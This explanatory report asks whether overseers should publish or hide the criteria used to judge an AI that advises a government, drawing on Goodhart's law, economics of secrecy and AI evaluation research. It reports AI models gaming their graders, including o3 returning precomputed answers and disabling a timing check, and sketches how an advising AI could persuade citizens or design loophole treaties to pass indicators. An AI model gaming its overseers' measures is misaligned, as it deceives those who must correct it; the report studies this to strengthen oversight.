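# Should the criteria for judging an AI's influence on society be public or concealed?

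## What is a steering AI, and what would it be judged on?

A steering AI is a hypothetical AI system with a lasting role in guiding a society's large decisions and no fixed idea of where that society should end up. A society that gave an AI this role would want overseers, people or bodies that judge its influence and have the power to correct, restrict or replace it. The overseers would need criteria, meaning what they consider good or bad in the AI's influence, and would have to decide whether to publish them.

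Publishing the criteria lets citizens check and contest them, while concealing them makes it harder for the AI to pursue a high score instead of what the score is meant to measure. Hardly anyone has written about this exact choice. The nearest work concerns secret test sets for AI models, a bank regulator's stress tests, and an argument in political philosophy over whether people must be able to know the principles that govern them. Answering the question requires drawing on those fields and having a clear idea of what the AI would be steering towards.

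### Viatopia

The philosopher William MacAskill calls this aim "viatopia". In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to AI far more capable than people, he defines it as an intermediate stage at which a society is "on track for a near-best future", whichever future that proves to be. He compares such a society to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should ultimately go but do know that higher ground would let them survey the terrain. He also compares it to a teenager with no career in mind, who can still see that a good education keeps options open.

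MacAskill contrasts the idea with two older ones, utopianism and protopianism. Utopianism means choosing an ideal end state and aiming for it. He objects that people in every generation have felt sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, and their descendants have found the mistakes obvious. Protopianism, the futurist Kevin Kelly's word for what Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, means fixing the most urgent problems one by one without an overall vision. MacAskill sees a lot in its favour, but he doubts that it helps us rank many huge problems that arrive together, for example when deciding whether to speed up AI and cure diseases sooner or to slow down and invest in wisdom and security.

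What would put a society in a good position? Part of his answer adapts John Rawls's primary goods, the things a rational person wants whatever else they want. A society's equivalents might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and very low catastrophic risk. He then adds conditions that help a society steer:

- a wide variety of futures stays possible;
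- people are able and motivated to reflect on their values;
- better arguments win out over time in collective deliberation;
- decision procedures help people realise what they value;
- the whole arrangement is stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

MacAskill calls the list provisional. Two of its conditions, open options and stable structures, are in tension, which matters for anyone who wants to score an AI against the list. A society in which every decision was easy to reverse would do badly on stability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave the US Constitutional Convention as an example of locking in a method that itself leaves room for experiment and change.

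A footnote in the newsletter version of the essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines viatopia more exactly. V* is the value of a best feasible outcome, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society is a viatopia if the expected value of its future is at least 0.5 × V*, using the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. An "outcome" is a society's whole history, so someone who thinks a seizure of power spoils whatever comes after it can refuse to count a benevolent dictator's future as near-best.

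One consequence, which MacAskill does not draw, is that a society with an even chance of the best feasible future and an even chance of a worthless one would just qualify. It could be a viatopia and still come to nothing. (For moral views that do not put numbers on value he offers another version, with a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. The coin-toss society would fail that.)

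Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, asked whether viatopia was a slightly vacuous idea, since it amounts to wanting a position from which things are likely to go well. MacAskill partly agreed. He called it a framework for organising thought, and said the questions within it mattered more than his current answers: how widely a society should spread power, which beings should hold it, and when and by what procedure to make the biggest decisions. Overseers who turned viatopia into a list of criteria would have to answer each of these questions, and reasonable people would object to some of the answers.

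### From the aim to an AI that steers

Throughout the *Viatopia* essay, MacAskill describes the aim as a society that can steer itself. He does not propose that an AI do the steering. In the 80,000 Hours interview he went further, saying that making an AI pursue one favourite moral theory and then handing over to it "seems very bad from a viatopian perspective". He also sketched a goal that designers might safely give an AI: a world with widely distributed power in which "AIs are not in charge". But he expects people to pass more and more of their decisions to AI advisers as they come to trust them.

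Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could become more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than human decision-makers. The blogger, then a visiting scholar at Forethought, says that before any handover people should have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, are good at philosophy, will revise their values, have coherent preferences, are intelligent enough for the decisions in question, and have done well at smaller tasks such as running a company. The blogger also calls for a period in which humans make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

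Bentham's Bulldog and MacAskill disagree largely about moral error. MacAskill wants power spread widely because he thinks any single actor probably has the wrong moral view, even after reflection. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a reflective AI would be more likely than people to find the right view.

AI companies are arguing about a cruder form of the same question. In November 2026, the news outlet Axios reported that people inside the AI company Anthropic commonly believe humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied holding this view. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes at length, he called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguished this from letting AI do specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

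An AI that advises a government falls between those two. Ministers keep the formal power to decide, so they haven't handed over governance. But if they follow the AI's advice nearly every time, on budgets, treaties and the law on new technologies, it has a large and lasting influence on the country's direction. From here on, this report considers that kind of steering AI. It doesn't require the kind of handover that Bentham's Bulldog recommends, but it resembles the consultation period that would come before one.

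### Criteria, indicators and a worked example

Suppose a national government takes advice from such an AI, and a board of overseers tracks 40 indicators of its influence. An indicator is a measurable stand-in for a criterion. The board cannot directly observe whether the country is keeping its options open, so it measures the share of large decisions that a later government could reverse within five years. To check whether people still exercise their own judgement, it tests what share of officials can explain a decision without the AI's help. It also surveys citizens on how far they trust public decisions. Other indicators cover areas such as catastrophic risk and the quality of public debate. The board combines all 40 into a yearly verdict and narrows the AI's role if the verdict is bad.

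Every indicator leaves something out. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone uses it as a target. One way this happens is gaming, which means raising the indicator without improving what it is supposed to measure. If reversibility were measured by the share of laws with a repeal clause, an AI could raise the figure by advising ministers to put one in every law, including laws whose effects no repeal would undo. The country would have no more options than before. Much of the case for secrecy depends on how far an AI needs to know the indicator to game it in this way.

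*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) is an attempt to measure a criterion of this kind on a smaller scale. It is a diagnostic test of whether AI assistants support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to wilfully shape their future by taking action in their environment. The results suggest a tension between supporting agency and current development practice, particularly training models to follow instructions. An AI that advises a government may likewise do exactly what ministers ask and still leave them less able to govern.

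In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, using a tool that keeps the raw text private. They define an AI as disempowering a person to the extent that it makes the person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. In one of their examples, a citizen is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could disempower her by wrongly persuading her that the forest is degraded scrubland, by pressing her into a view of economic need that she does not hold, or by drafting a public comment that misstates her position.

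Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the severe kinds, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. This finding is about potential because the researchers could mostly see what a conversation might lead to, not what the person later believed or did, although they found some users who regretted sending messages the AI had drafted. They also worked from single conversations, so their data would not show a slow shift in how a whole country makes its decisions.

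The definition still helps in choosing indicators. Sharma and colleagues do not count every lost skill as disempowerment. For example, a person who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost nothing that matters to her judgement. By that standard, the board should not mind if officials can no longer do the AI's arithmetic, as long as they can still say why the government chose one policy over another. Without that ability, they cannot notice a bad choice. The indicator on explaining decisions is therefore fairly sound, provided it tests whether officials can give the reasons for a decision rather than whether they know the technique.

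### Why its influence is hard to judge

Society has no agreed end state against which to judge a steering AI. With a driverless car, anyone can check whether it reached its destination and whether it hit something on the way. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) advises people to act as if they had "almost no idea" what the best achievable futures would be like. The overseers therefore have to judge the country's position rather than its arrival. On the footnoted definition, a position is good or bad according to the probabilities an ideally informed observer would assign, but the overseers have no such observer to consult. Waiting for the result would not settle the matter either, since luck can make a good position end badly or a bad one end well.

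The board also cannot observe what would have happened if a country had not followed the AI's advice on a treaty. Medical researchers learn what a drug does by comparing patients who took it with similar patients who did not, but other countries make poor controls because they differ in many ways and may be taking advice from the same AI or a closely related one. The board cannot average over many decisions either, as one can with a weather forecaster's daily predictions, because the largest decisions are few and each is different. A steady improvement in the 40 indicators could come from good advice, good luck, or gaming.

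The AI may also change the people who judge it. Officials learn their jobs while working with it, and citizens discuss political and ethical questions with AI systems of their own. MacAskill said in the 80,000 Hours interview that AI may already be affecting people's views on both. If the AI gradually shifts what people regard as a good decision, their approval of it can rise even if its decisions don't improve.

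In a study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-baseline approval, measured by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They leave open whether this reflects a weakness in short-term ratings or a robust human desire to defer. Either explanation is a problem for the trust survey in the 40-indicator example. The finding is a correlation, and rating a chat is very different from trusting a government, so it does not show that an advising AI would win trust by weakening people's judgement. It does show that people can approve of conversations that may weaken their hold on their own judgement. A board that gave heavy weight to reported trust could therefore reward an AI for having that effect.

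### What the overseers could hide, and from whom

Asking whether "the criteria" should be public raises several questions, because a scheme of this kind has separate layers, and the board could publish some and withhold others.

| Layer | In the 40-indicator example |
|---|---|
| Criteria | Large decisions should stay reversible |
| Indicators | The share of large decisions reversible within five years |
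| Weights | Reversibility counts three times as much as reported trust |
| Pass marks | The board narrows the AI's role if the share falls below 70% |
| Data sources | The ministries whose files the auditors sample |
| Timing | The months in which they sample, and the date the results come out |

A society could openly debate whether reversibility matters while its auditors kept secret which files they would inspect. It could also publish many statistics without saying what they were for.

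The board might want to keep a layer from the AI, from the company that develops it, or from the public, for different reasons. A company that knew the indicators could train its next model to do well on them, and that model would then aim for high scores without having read the list. The company may also hold the data. Three of the 40 indicators could easily depend on records of how officials use the AI, and the company might store those records on its computers, much as the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied came from Anthropic's service.

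The board has much less freedom to show the indicators to the public while hiding them from the AI, because the AI can read whatever the whole public can read. An adviser on national policy needs the news, the statute book and the record of parliamentary debates, and would give worse advice without them. Even if the board could filter out every official mention of the indicators, citizens and journalists would still discuss them in the places where the AI gets its information. Delaying publication would keep the indicators from the AI only until the delay ended.

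So to keep something from the AI, the board must also keep it from nearly everyone else and trust a small group with it. An informed public and an uninformed AI would suit the overseers best, but they cannot have this with anything published in full. The board could instead inform the AI and not the public, but this has few advantages, because citizens would lose the chance to object and the AI could still aim at the measure.

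## When does knowing the criteria let an AI defeat them?

Publishing the 40 indicators would also reveal them to the AI. The damage would depend on how an indicator stops accurately measuring the criterion it stands for. This can happen in several ways, most of which do not require the AI to know the indicator.

### The four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cannot observe a goal directly and so makes choices using a measure of it. The paper gives four ways that optimizing for the measure can stop it from tracking the goal. In the 40-indicator example, the regulator is the board of overseers.

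The regressional form comes from noise. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, the highest score is probably due partly to luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Suppose the board tries several versions of the AI and keeps the one with the highest reported trust. If survey error varies as much between versions as real trust does, and both follow a bell curve, a version that scores 20 points above average will typically be only 10 points above average in real trust. The AI does not cause this and need not know about the survey. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is often mild, because the winning version is still probably better than the average one.

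*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proved that the effect of pushing a measure ever higher depends on the tail of its error, meaning how often very large errors occur. Pushing the measure higher either stops helping the goal (the weak case) or harms it (the strong case), and harm is more likely when the tail is long. An AI that could swing the opinion of a whole country might well produce very large errors in a trust survey.

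In the extremal form, a measure tracks the goal over the range people have observed but not outside it. If the share of large decisions that a later government could reverse rose from 50% to 70%, the country would probably have more options. At 100%, it could not sign a binding treaty or found an institution that was hard to abolish. It would then lose the stability that viatopia also requires. Any strong push could raise the share that far, whether it came from the AI, from ministers who liked the statistic, or from the board's habit of rewarding increases. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change is sharp.

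The causal form arises when someone acts on the measure and so changes its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a teacher who alters test scores without improving learning. The board might notice that ministries whose officials can explain their decisions also make better ones, because careful ministries do both. If it then ordered coaching in how to explain decisions, the indicator would rise without any improvement in the decisions. The overseers would have caused the problem themselves, and the AI might know nothing about it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar case from AI training. If long answers tend to be informative, an automatic scorer may learn to reward length, and selecting by its scores will produce longer answers that are no better.

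The adversarial form needs another agent with goals of its own. In one variant, the agent learns which measure the regulator will use and favours options where the measure's errors serve the agent's goal. Suppose an AI wants officials to rely on it more and knows that the board measures reported trust. It can choose ways of raising trust that also raise reliance, and the board's approval will then promote reliance. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe the "cobra effect", named after a supposed episode in colonial India. In the story, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill, which they would have had no reason to do without knowing what the reward was for.

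Of the four forms, only the adversarial one depends on the AI knowing the measure, or at least having a good idea of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set that form aside in 2022 because the models it studied were not powerful enough for it. It is no longer safe to assume that about current models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3, when asked to write fast code, found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed and returned it. The model also disabled a step that the scoring system needed to measure the real running time.

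### Selection without knowledge

An AI can also come to fit a hidden measure without anyone, including the AI, working out what the measure is. This happens if overseers or developers keep the versions that score well and discard the rest.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which a system produces one of three outputs. Two appear 49% of the time each and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true quality of only 0.4, but it gets the highest score because the scorer gives some weight to an irrelevant feature. Someone who takes a single output will rarely get the bad one. On these figures, even though the system learns nothing between draws, someone who keeps the highest-scoring of 10 outputs will get the bad one about 18% of the time, and someone who keeps the highest-scoring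 of 100 will get it about 87% of the time.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to select for a scorer's mistakes. In one working system, revised instructions raised an AI judge's approval rate for the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Wahi also notes that some errors are harmless. If the trust survey overstated trust by five points for every version of the AI, the board would still rank the versions correctly.

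Training produces the same effect on a larger scale. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and science questions. A second model, the verifier, marked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question. The models being trained never saw the criteria. The researchers then had three stronger models from different companies check the same answers against the same criteria, and counted a newly won mark as undeserved if all three rejected it. With a weak verifier, the undeserved share of newly won marks rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. For about a third of all undeserved marks, the criterion asked for two things and the verifier accepted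 one.

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how closely the model's ordinary answers resembled those it gave when shown the criteria. The resemblance grew at first, so the model was in effect learning criteria it had never read. Under the weak verifier, the resemblance levelled off or fell partway through training, while the verifier's marks kept rising. The later gains in marks therefore seem to have come largely from the verifier's mistakes. A board that hid the text of its criteria could likewise pass on to an AI the mistakes of whoever applied them.

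Criteria not used in selection can still reveal the problem. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on one set of criteria improved on those but got worse on physicians' criteria that the researchers had held out. Its answer to "My baby has a fever" was over 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria. AI judges that compared answers without a list of criteria also preferred the untrained model.

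Overseers cannot rely entirely on keeping criteria out of the selection process, because a board that never acts on its verdicts has no influence. But the danger depends heavily on how strong the selection is. A board that issues one verdict a year and replaces the AI every few years chooses among a handful of versions, which is much closer to the 10 draws above than to a training run. The danger would be greater if the AI's developer built a model to imitate the board's scoring and trained the AI against it thousands of times.

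*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises earlier work as saying that the gap between measure and goal widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the measure, whatever the optimiser intends. This fits the evidence on selection but seems too strong for the adversarial form, in which the AI's intentions and knowledge both affect which gap it finds.

### What knowledge adds

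Knowing the criteria matters most when an AI chooses between options by how they affect its score. Suppose the board will give an AI a favourable yearly verdict if the AI raises reported trust, an indicator the board counts, by 10 points. The verdict is worth 100 units of effort to the AI. It could give better advice, so that decisions improve and citizens have reason to trust them, which would take 60 units. Or it could persuade citizens that existing decisions are good, which would take 10.

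Better decisions would also improve many other things a board might measure, so we assume they earn the favourable verdict whichever indicator the board uses. Persuasion earns it only if the board uses trust as its indicator. All of these numbers are invented. The last three rows show the verdict's expected value minus the cost.

| | Better decisions | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 60 | 10 |
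| Net gain if the AI knows the board counts trust | 40 | 90 |
| Net gain if it thinks there is a 50% chance | 40 | 40 |
| Net gain if it thinks there is a 20% chance | 40 | 10 |

An AI that knows the indicator strongly prefers persuasion. Hiding the indicator changes its choice only if it thinks there is less than a 50% chance that the board counts trust. Trust is an obvious thing to ask citizens about, so a capable AI might put that chance well above 50% without seeing any list of criteria.

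Secrecy also helps here only because honest work brings a large enough net gain. If better decisions required 95 units, their net gain would be 5, and an AI that saw only a 20% chance of success would still choose persuasion. Economic models of secrecy treat this trade-off more generally.

METR found that o3 gamed its tests far more often on tasks where it could see the whole scoring function. METR suggests that seeing the function made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to consider doing so. But those tasks were also harder and ran on different supporting software, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the function.

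### How often is gaming possible?

Governments and companies often refuse to disclose how they make automated decisions, on the grounds that people would game the system. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that gaming is possible in far fewer cases than this reasoning suggests, and they propose three tests.

The first is how closely the proxy (their word for an indicator) tracks what the decision-maker cares about. A software company that screened applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines would be easy to fool. If it used grades in software engineering courses instead, most applicants would have to learn the material to do well.

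The second is how easily the person can alter the proxy. A short applicant cannot change their height to satisfy a rule about it. A drug smuggler could avoid suspicion by buying plane tickets two weeks ahead with a credit card, but might then lose the advantages of paying cash at the last minute. Algorithms that combine many features are even harder to game, because a person would have to understand the combination and change several features together.

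The third is whether altering the proxy leads to a wrong decision. Someone who starts paying her debts on time because she learns that lenders reward it is acting strategically, but she has also become a better borrower, so the lender is right to approve her.

Disclosure causes this kind of harm only when it fails all three tests. Cofone and Strandburg point out that even then, the decision-maker may be able to adopt a stronger proxy instead of hiding a weak one. They add that decision-makers have their own reasons to exaggerate the threat, since secrecy also hides bias and careless design.

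Cofone and Strandburg's argument is persuasive for people applying for loans, jobs or parole. It is much harder to apply to a steering AI, because many of the indicators used to judge it would only loosely track what they are meant to measure, and the AI could alter far more than an applicant can. They argue that officials can generally disclose which outcome an algorithm predicts, because the people being assessed have no control over that choice. But an AI that advises on legislation could propose a new legal definition of a "large decision" and so change what the reversibility indicator counts. If it drafts the files that auditors sample, it also supplies part of the evidence about itself.

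Complexity would also protect the board less against an AI. Almost no applicant can coordinate changes across 40 indicators, but an AI that advises on budgets, schools and the law at once has many of the means to do so. Hiding the weights would not help much against easy changes that raise one indicator without lowering another, since the AI could make all of them. The AI would be largely unable to manipulate some indicators, such as deaths in an epidemic, provided an independent office counted them.

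The case for publication is stronger if we ask whether altering the proxy causes a wrong decision. Suppose the AI learns that officials must be able to explain decisions. If it responds by teaching them well, both the indicator and what it is meant to measure improve, but if it teaches them to recite prepared answers, only the indicator does. For each indicator, then, the board could look for the easiest way to raise it and ask whether it would be glad if the AI did that. A well-designed examination of officials might pass this test. A count of repeal clauses would fail, as would a survey of trust that persuasion could move.

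### Can an AI exploit every published audit?

A more sweeping argument holds that publication is fatal to any audit. Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*, base it on Kleene's recursion theorem, a 1938 result in the theory of computation. The theorem implies that a program can contain and use a description of its own code. The argument runs as follows:

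1. Take an audit that examines any program's code and always returns a pass or a fail.
2. Write a program that applies this audit to its own code.
3. If the result is a pass, the program does something harmful that the audit does not detect. If the result is a fail, the program behaves well.
4. Suppose the audit fails the program. The program then behaves well, and well-behaved programs pass, which is a contradiction. So the audit must pass the program, and the program does harm.

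The last step depends on the audit passing every program that behaves well. A stricter audit, which sometimes fails harmless programs, avoids the contradiction. It can fail this program, which will then behave well, so the only error is a false alarm. Overseers choosing an AI to advise a government might accept quite a few false alarms. The formal statement of the theorem is also weak because it assumes that some program fails the real objective and might still pass the audit, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

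Even where the argument holds, the exploiting program exists whether or not anyone has published the audit, because the proof concerns which programs are possible. Publication makes such a program easier to find, since anyone with the audit's code can write it directly instead of guessing or experimenting. Alpay and Alakkad treat their theorem as a formal argument for withholding part of an evaluation, though they acknowledge that an agent might learn the rule by trial and error. The case for secrecy depends on how hard that would be, which the theorem does not estimate.

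Random inspection further weakens the argument for secrecy. If auditors wait until the AI has finished its work and then choose at random which files to inspect, the AI can't predict the verdict even if it knows the complete rule.

Unlike the audit in the theorem, which judges code, the board in the 40-indicator example mostly judges what has happened in the country. The AI therefore cannot use the original trick of obtaining a pass and then doing harm at no risk, because the next year's verdict will cover any harm that an indicator registers. But an AI that knows the indicators can still predict how each plan would score and look for harm that none of them registers. For example, a treaty that governments may leave only during its first five years would count as reversible, because the board's indicator measures whether a later government could reverse a decision within five years. An indicator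 may also register permanent harm too late for the board to act.

### Guidance or a target

Whether an AI would propose such a treaty depends largely on what it is trying to achieve. Researchers who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend distinguish between caring about something and optimising the judgement of whoever grades it. An AI that cared whether officials understood their decisions would reject a plan to have them memorise answers, because they would understand no more than before. An AI that aimed for a high grade on officials' understanding would not have that reason to reject the plan, and might well prefer it if the examiners could not tell recitation from understanding, because it took less effort.

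The two could behave alike for years, as long as good work was the easiest way to get a good grade. They would start to behave differently once the grade-seeking AI was capable enough to find plans that the grader overrated. The more plans it searched, the more likely the highest-graded plan would come first because of a grading error, as with the 100 draws from the three-output system.

Published criteria guide an AI that shares its overseers' aims. Without them, it might misjudge how the public wants to balance reversibility against stability. Something similar happens with coding systems. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that hiding the tests from AI models nearly eliminated successful cheating on impossible tasks but also made the models worse at ordinary ones, presumably because they had been using the tests partly to learn what the code was supposed to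 do.

Even a well-meaning AI could choose badly if it ranked policies purely by their predicted effect on the 40 indicators. It could pick policies whose predicted effects were too favorable by chance, or push one indicator to a harmful extreme. It would do better to treat the indicators as evidence of whether the criteria are met, which would require knowing the board's reasons as well as its formulas.

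An AI that seeks a good score treats the criteria as a target. Explaining their purpose may not help, because the AI may recognise what the user wants and still not act on it. When METR asked o3 whether one of its shortcuts adhered to the user's intentions, the model consistently answered no. On another task, instructing it not to cheat made almost no difference.

Overseers may not know which kind of AI they have, and their own use of the scores could change the answer. As METR observes, reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, finds and strengthens whatever strategies earn a high reward. A developer that repeatedly retrained an AI on the board's verdicts could turn one that cared about good government into one that sought good verdicts, even if the AI never saw the criteria.

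## When does secrecy improve behaviour, and what does it cost?

In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) trace the economic case for secrecy to Jeremy Bentham. In 1830 he argued that candidates for the civil service should not know which part of the syllabus their examination would cover, so that they would have to learn all of it. Later economists have found that whether this reasoning holds depends on how the person being judged feels about risk. Secrecy also usually leaves honest people worse off in some way.

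### Hidden weights and balanced effort

Suppose an AI has 10 units of effort to divide between two tasks, each scored by its own indicator. A point takes 1 unit of effort on the first task and 1.02 units on the second. If the board publishes equal weights, only the total counts, so the AI puts all its effort into the first task.

Now suppose the board will score only one task, chosen by a coin toss after the work is done. The AI knows this but cannot predict the toss. Suppose also that it values a score at its square root. This makes it risk-averse, because going from 0 to 5 points matters more to it than going from 5 to 10. Leaving aside the 2% difference in cost, an even split guarantees a score of 5, which is worth √5, or about 2.24. Putting everything into one task yields 10 or nothing with equal probability, which is worth half of √10, or about 1.58. The AI will therefore split its effort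 almost evenly.

| How the AI values a score | Even split | Everything on one task |
|---|---|---|
| Its square root (dislikes risk) | 2.24 | 1.58 |
| The score itself (indifferent to risk) | 5 | 5 |
| Its square (likes risk) | 25 | 50 |

Secrecy loses this benefit if the AI is indifferent to risk. The two plans are then worth the same to it, so the 2% difference leads it to put all its effort back into the less demanding task. An AI that likes risk would concentrate its effort even if the tasks were equally demanding. Secrecy makes this AI's behaviour worse, because published equal weights would give it no reason to do that.

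In the full model, an employer hires a worker for two tasks and benefits most when the worker does some of both. The worker finds one task easier, and only he knows which. He dislikes risk, and his pay rises linearly with his measured performance, which includes random error. Ederer and colleagues prove that with published pay rates, the employer cannot get both kinds of worker to do both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts. A contract that pays extra for one task, to encourage workers who find it hard, is even more attractive to workers who find it easy.

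The alternative is a coin toss that decides which task earns the full rate β and which earns a lower rate kβ. If the worker does some of both tasks, the gap between his efforts is

gap = ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]

where λ is the cost of the dearer task relative to the cheaper one and r measures his dislike of risk. The gap narrows as he dislikes risk more or as the two pay rates move further apart, and it widens as the cost difference grows.

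The employer has to pay the worker extra for bearing the risk, and this can cost more than balanced effort is worth. Publishing is better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker is not risk-averse enough to do both tasks, or if the employer cares little about balance. Hiding the draw is better when balance matters a lot and the worker finds one task only slightly easier than the other. It is also better when the worker is very risk-averse and the measures are accurate, or when the measurement errors on the two tasks are tiny or nearly always move together.

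The worker in this model knows both pay schedules and the odds, so the model supports hiding only which indicators are drawn from a published list, not hiding the list itself. Ederer and colleagues also exclude complicated pay formulas. They acknowledge that a published one could do better than the coin toss, but say it would be hard to describe and understand. An AI would have less trouble understanding it. If the board in the example announced that it would count only the lower of the two scores, the AI would balance its effort whatever its attitude to risk. This rule would work less well with 40 noisy indicators, because the lowest score will often be the result of bad luck.

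### Random rules for agents who don't mind risk

A random rule can deter gaming even when people are not risk-averse, if it reduces the gain from gaming. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) considers an evaluator who accepts or rejects people on a visible feature. People can alter the feature at a cost, but this does not make them better qualified. In one example, half the people have a feature value of 2 and are qualified, and the other half have a value of 1 and are not. Acceptance is worth 1, and raising the feature from 1 to 2 costs 0.5.

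If the evaluator accepts only people with a 2, everyone with a 1 moves up and gets in. No fixed rule is right more than half the time. Suppose the evaluator instead announces that it will accept everyone with a 2 and a random half of those with a 1. Moving up improves a person's chances by 0.5, which is exactly what they lose by moving, so nobody moves. The evaluator then judges all the qualified people and half of the others correctly, for an accuracy of 75%.

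This rule requires the evaluator to accept people it knows to be unqualified, and it is hard to stick to. Once everyone has left their feature unchanged, the evaluator could reject everyone with a 1 and be right every time. If people expect it to do this, they will alter their features after all. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation exists whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed rule. They suggest using noisier information instead, since an institution can more easily commit to seeing less than to ignoring what it has seen.

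Secrecy can also spread the threat of punishment too thinly. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares high-stakes school tests to the policing of speeding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the police can watch one of ten stretches of road and the fine is 100. If they hide their position, the expected fine for speeding on any stretch is 10. A driver who gains 5 per stretch from speeding will obey the limit everywhere, but one who gains 20 will ignore it everywhere. If the police announce their position, both drivers will slow down on that stretch and nowhere else. Secrecy therefore works better on the first driver and publication on the second. Lazear concludes that schools should announce the exact requirements of a test to pupils who find learning difficult.

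A steering AI could be in either position. If good work on all 40 indicators would take more effort than a favourable verdict is worth to the AI, a board might get more good work from it by naming just five of them.

### What secrecy does to honest subjects

People who face a secret rule still try to work out what it is, and some of them get it wrong. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study a lender that sets a higher bar because it expects applicants to adjust their finances to its rule, but keeps the rule secret. Applicants infer the rule from past decisions they have seen. The "price of opacity" is the lender's error rate with the rule secret minus its error rate with the same rule published. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits Ghalme and colleagues with first showing, for this kind of problem, that the price can be positive, so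 secrecy can make the lender less accurate.

Small misunderstandings can have large effects. Applicants do no more than they think they need to, so many end up right at what they believe is the bar. If they slightly underestimate it, the lender rejects all of them, including people who would have repaid.

Ghalme and colleagues simulated this with 20,222 loan records from the lending platform Prosper. Hiding the rule raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few past decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few decisions, roughly half of the creditworthy ones were denied loans they would have got under a published rule. One simulated applicant would have qualified on her true record, but she had mostly seen refusals, changed her finances because of them, and was rejected.

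Secrecy can also help the lender, since applicants' mistakes sometimes happen to cancel out the lender's. When it does harm, this is partly because the lender sets its bar for well-informed applicants and then leaves them uninformed. A lender that knew what applicants believed could choose a better rule. A board that kept its indicators secret would not know what the AI believed about them, so it could easily repeat the lender's mistake. For example, an honest AI might carefully teach senior officials to explain decisions while the board was testing junior ones.

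*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows how an evaluator can gain from publishing its rule even if everyone then games part of it. A firm wants to hire talented applicants and looks at two features. One, such as education, makes people more productive, and talented applicants can improve it more easily. The other is merely correlated with talent, and anyone can fake it with almost no effort once they know what it is. While the rule is secret, the correlated feature helps talented applicants stand out, so they invest less in education. When the firm publishes the rule, untalented applicants fake that feature and it becomes useless. Talented applicants then have to invest more in education to stand out. If education is much easier for them than for untalented applicants, the firm can tell the two groups apart. If it is only slightly easier, both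 groups invest, and the firm can still gain if education raises productivity enough.

In most cases where the firm prefers to publish, applicants are worse off because they bear the burden of the extra education. That matters less if the applicant is an AI. The harder condition to meet is that some indicator must involve work that is valuable in itself, such as teaching officials well. If the board published its whole list and the trust survey became worthless as a result, the AI would have to earn its verdict through such work. But the list would need to contain enough work that the AI could not easily fake.

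### Why a hidden test makes banks too cautious

Bank regulators run stress tests to estimate how much capital a bank would have left after a hypothetical crisis. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2020) ask whether a regulator should show banks the model behind these estimates, a choice the US Federal Reserve has had to make.

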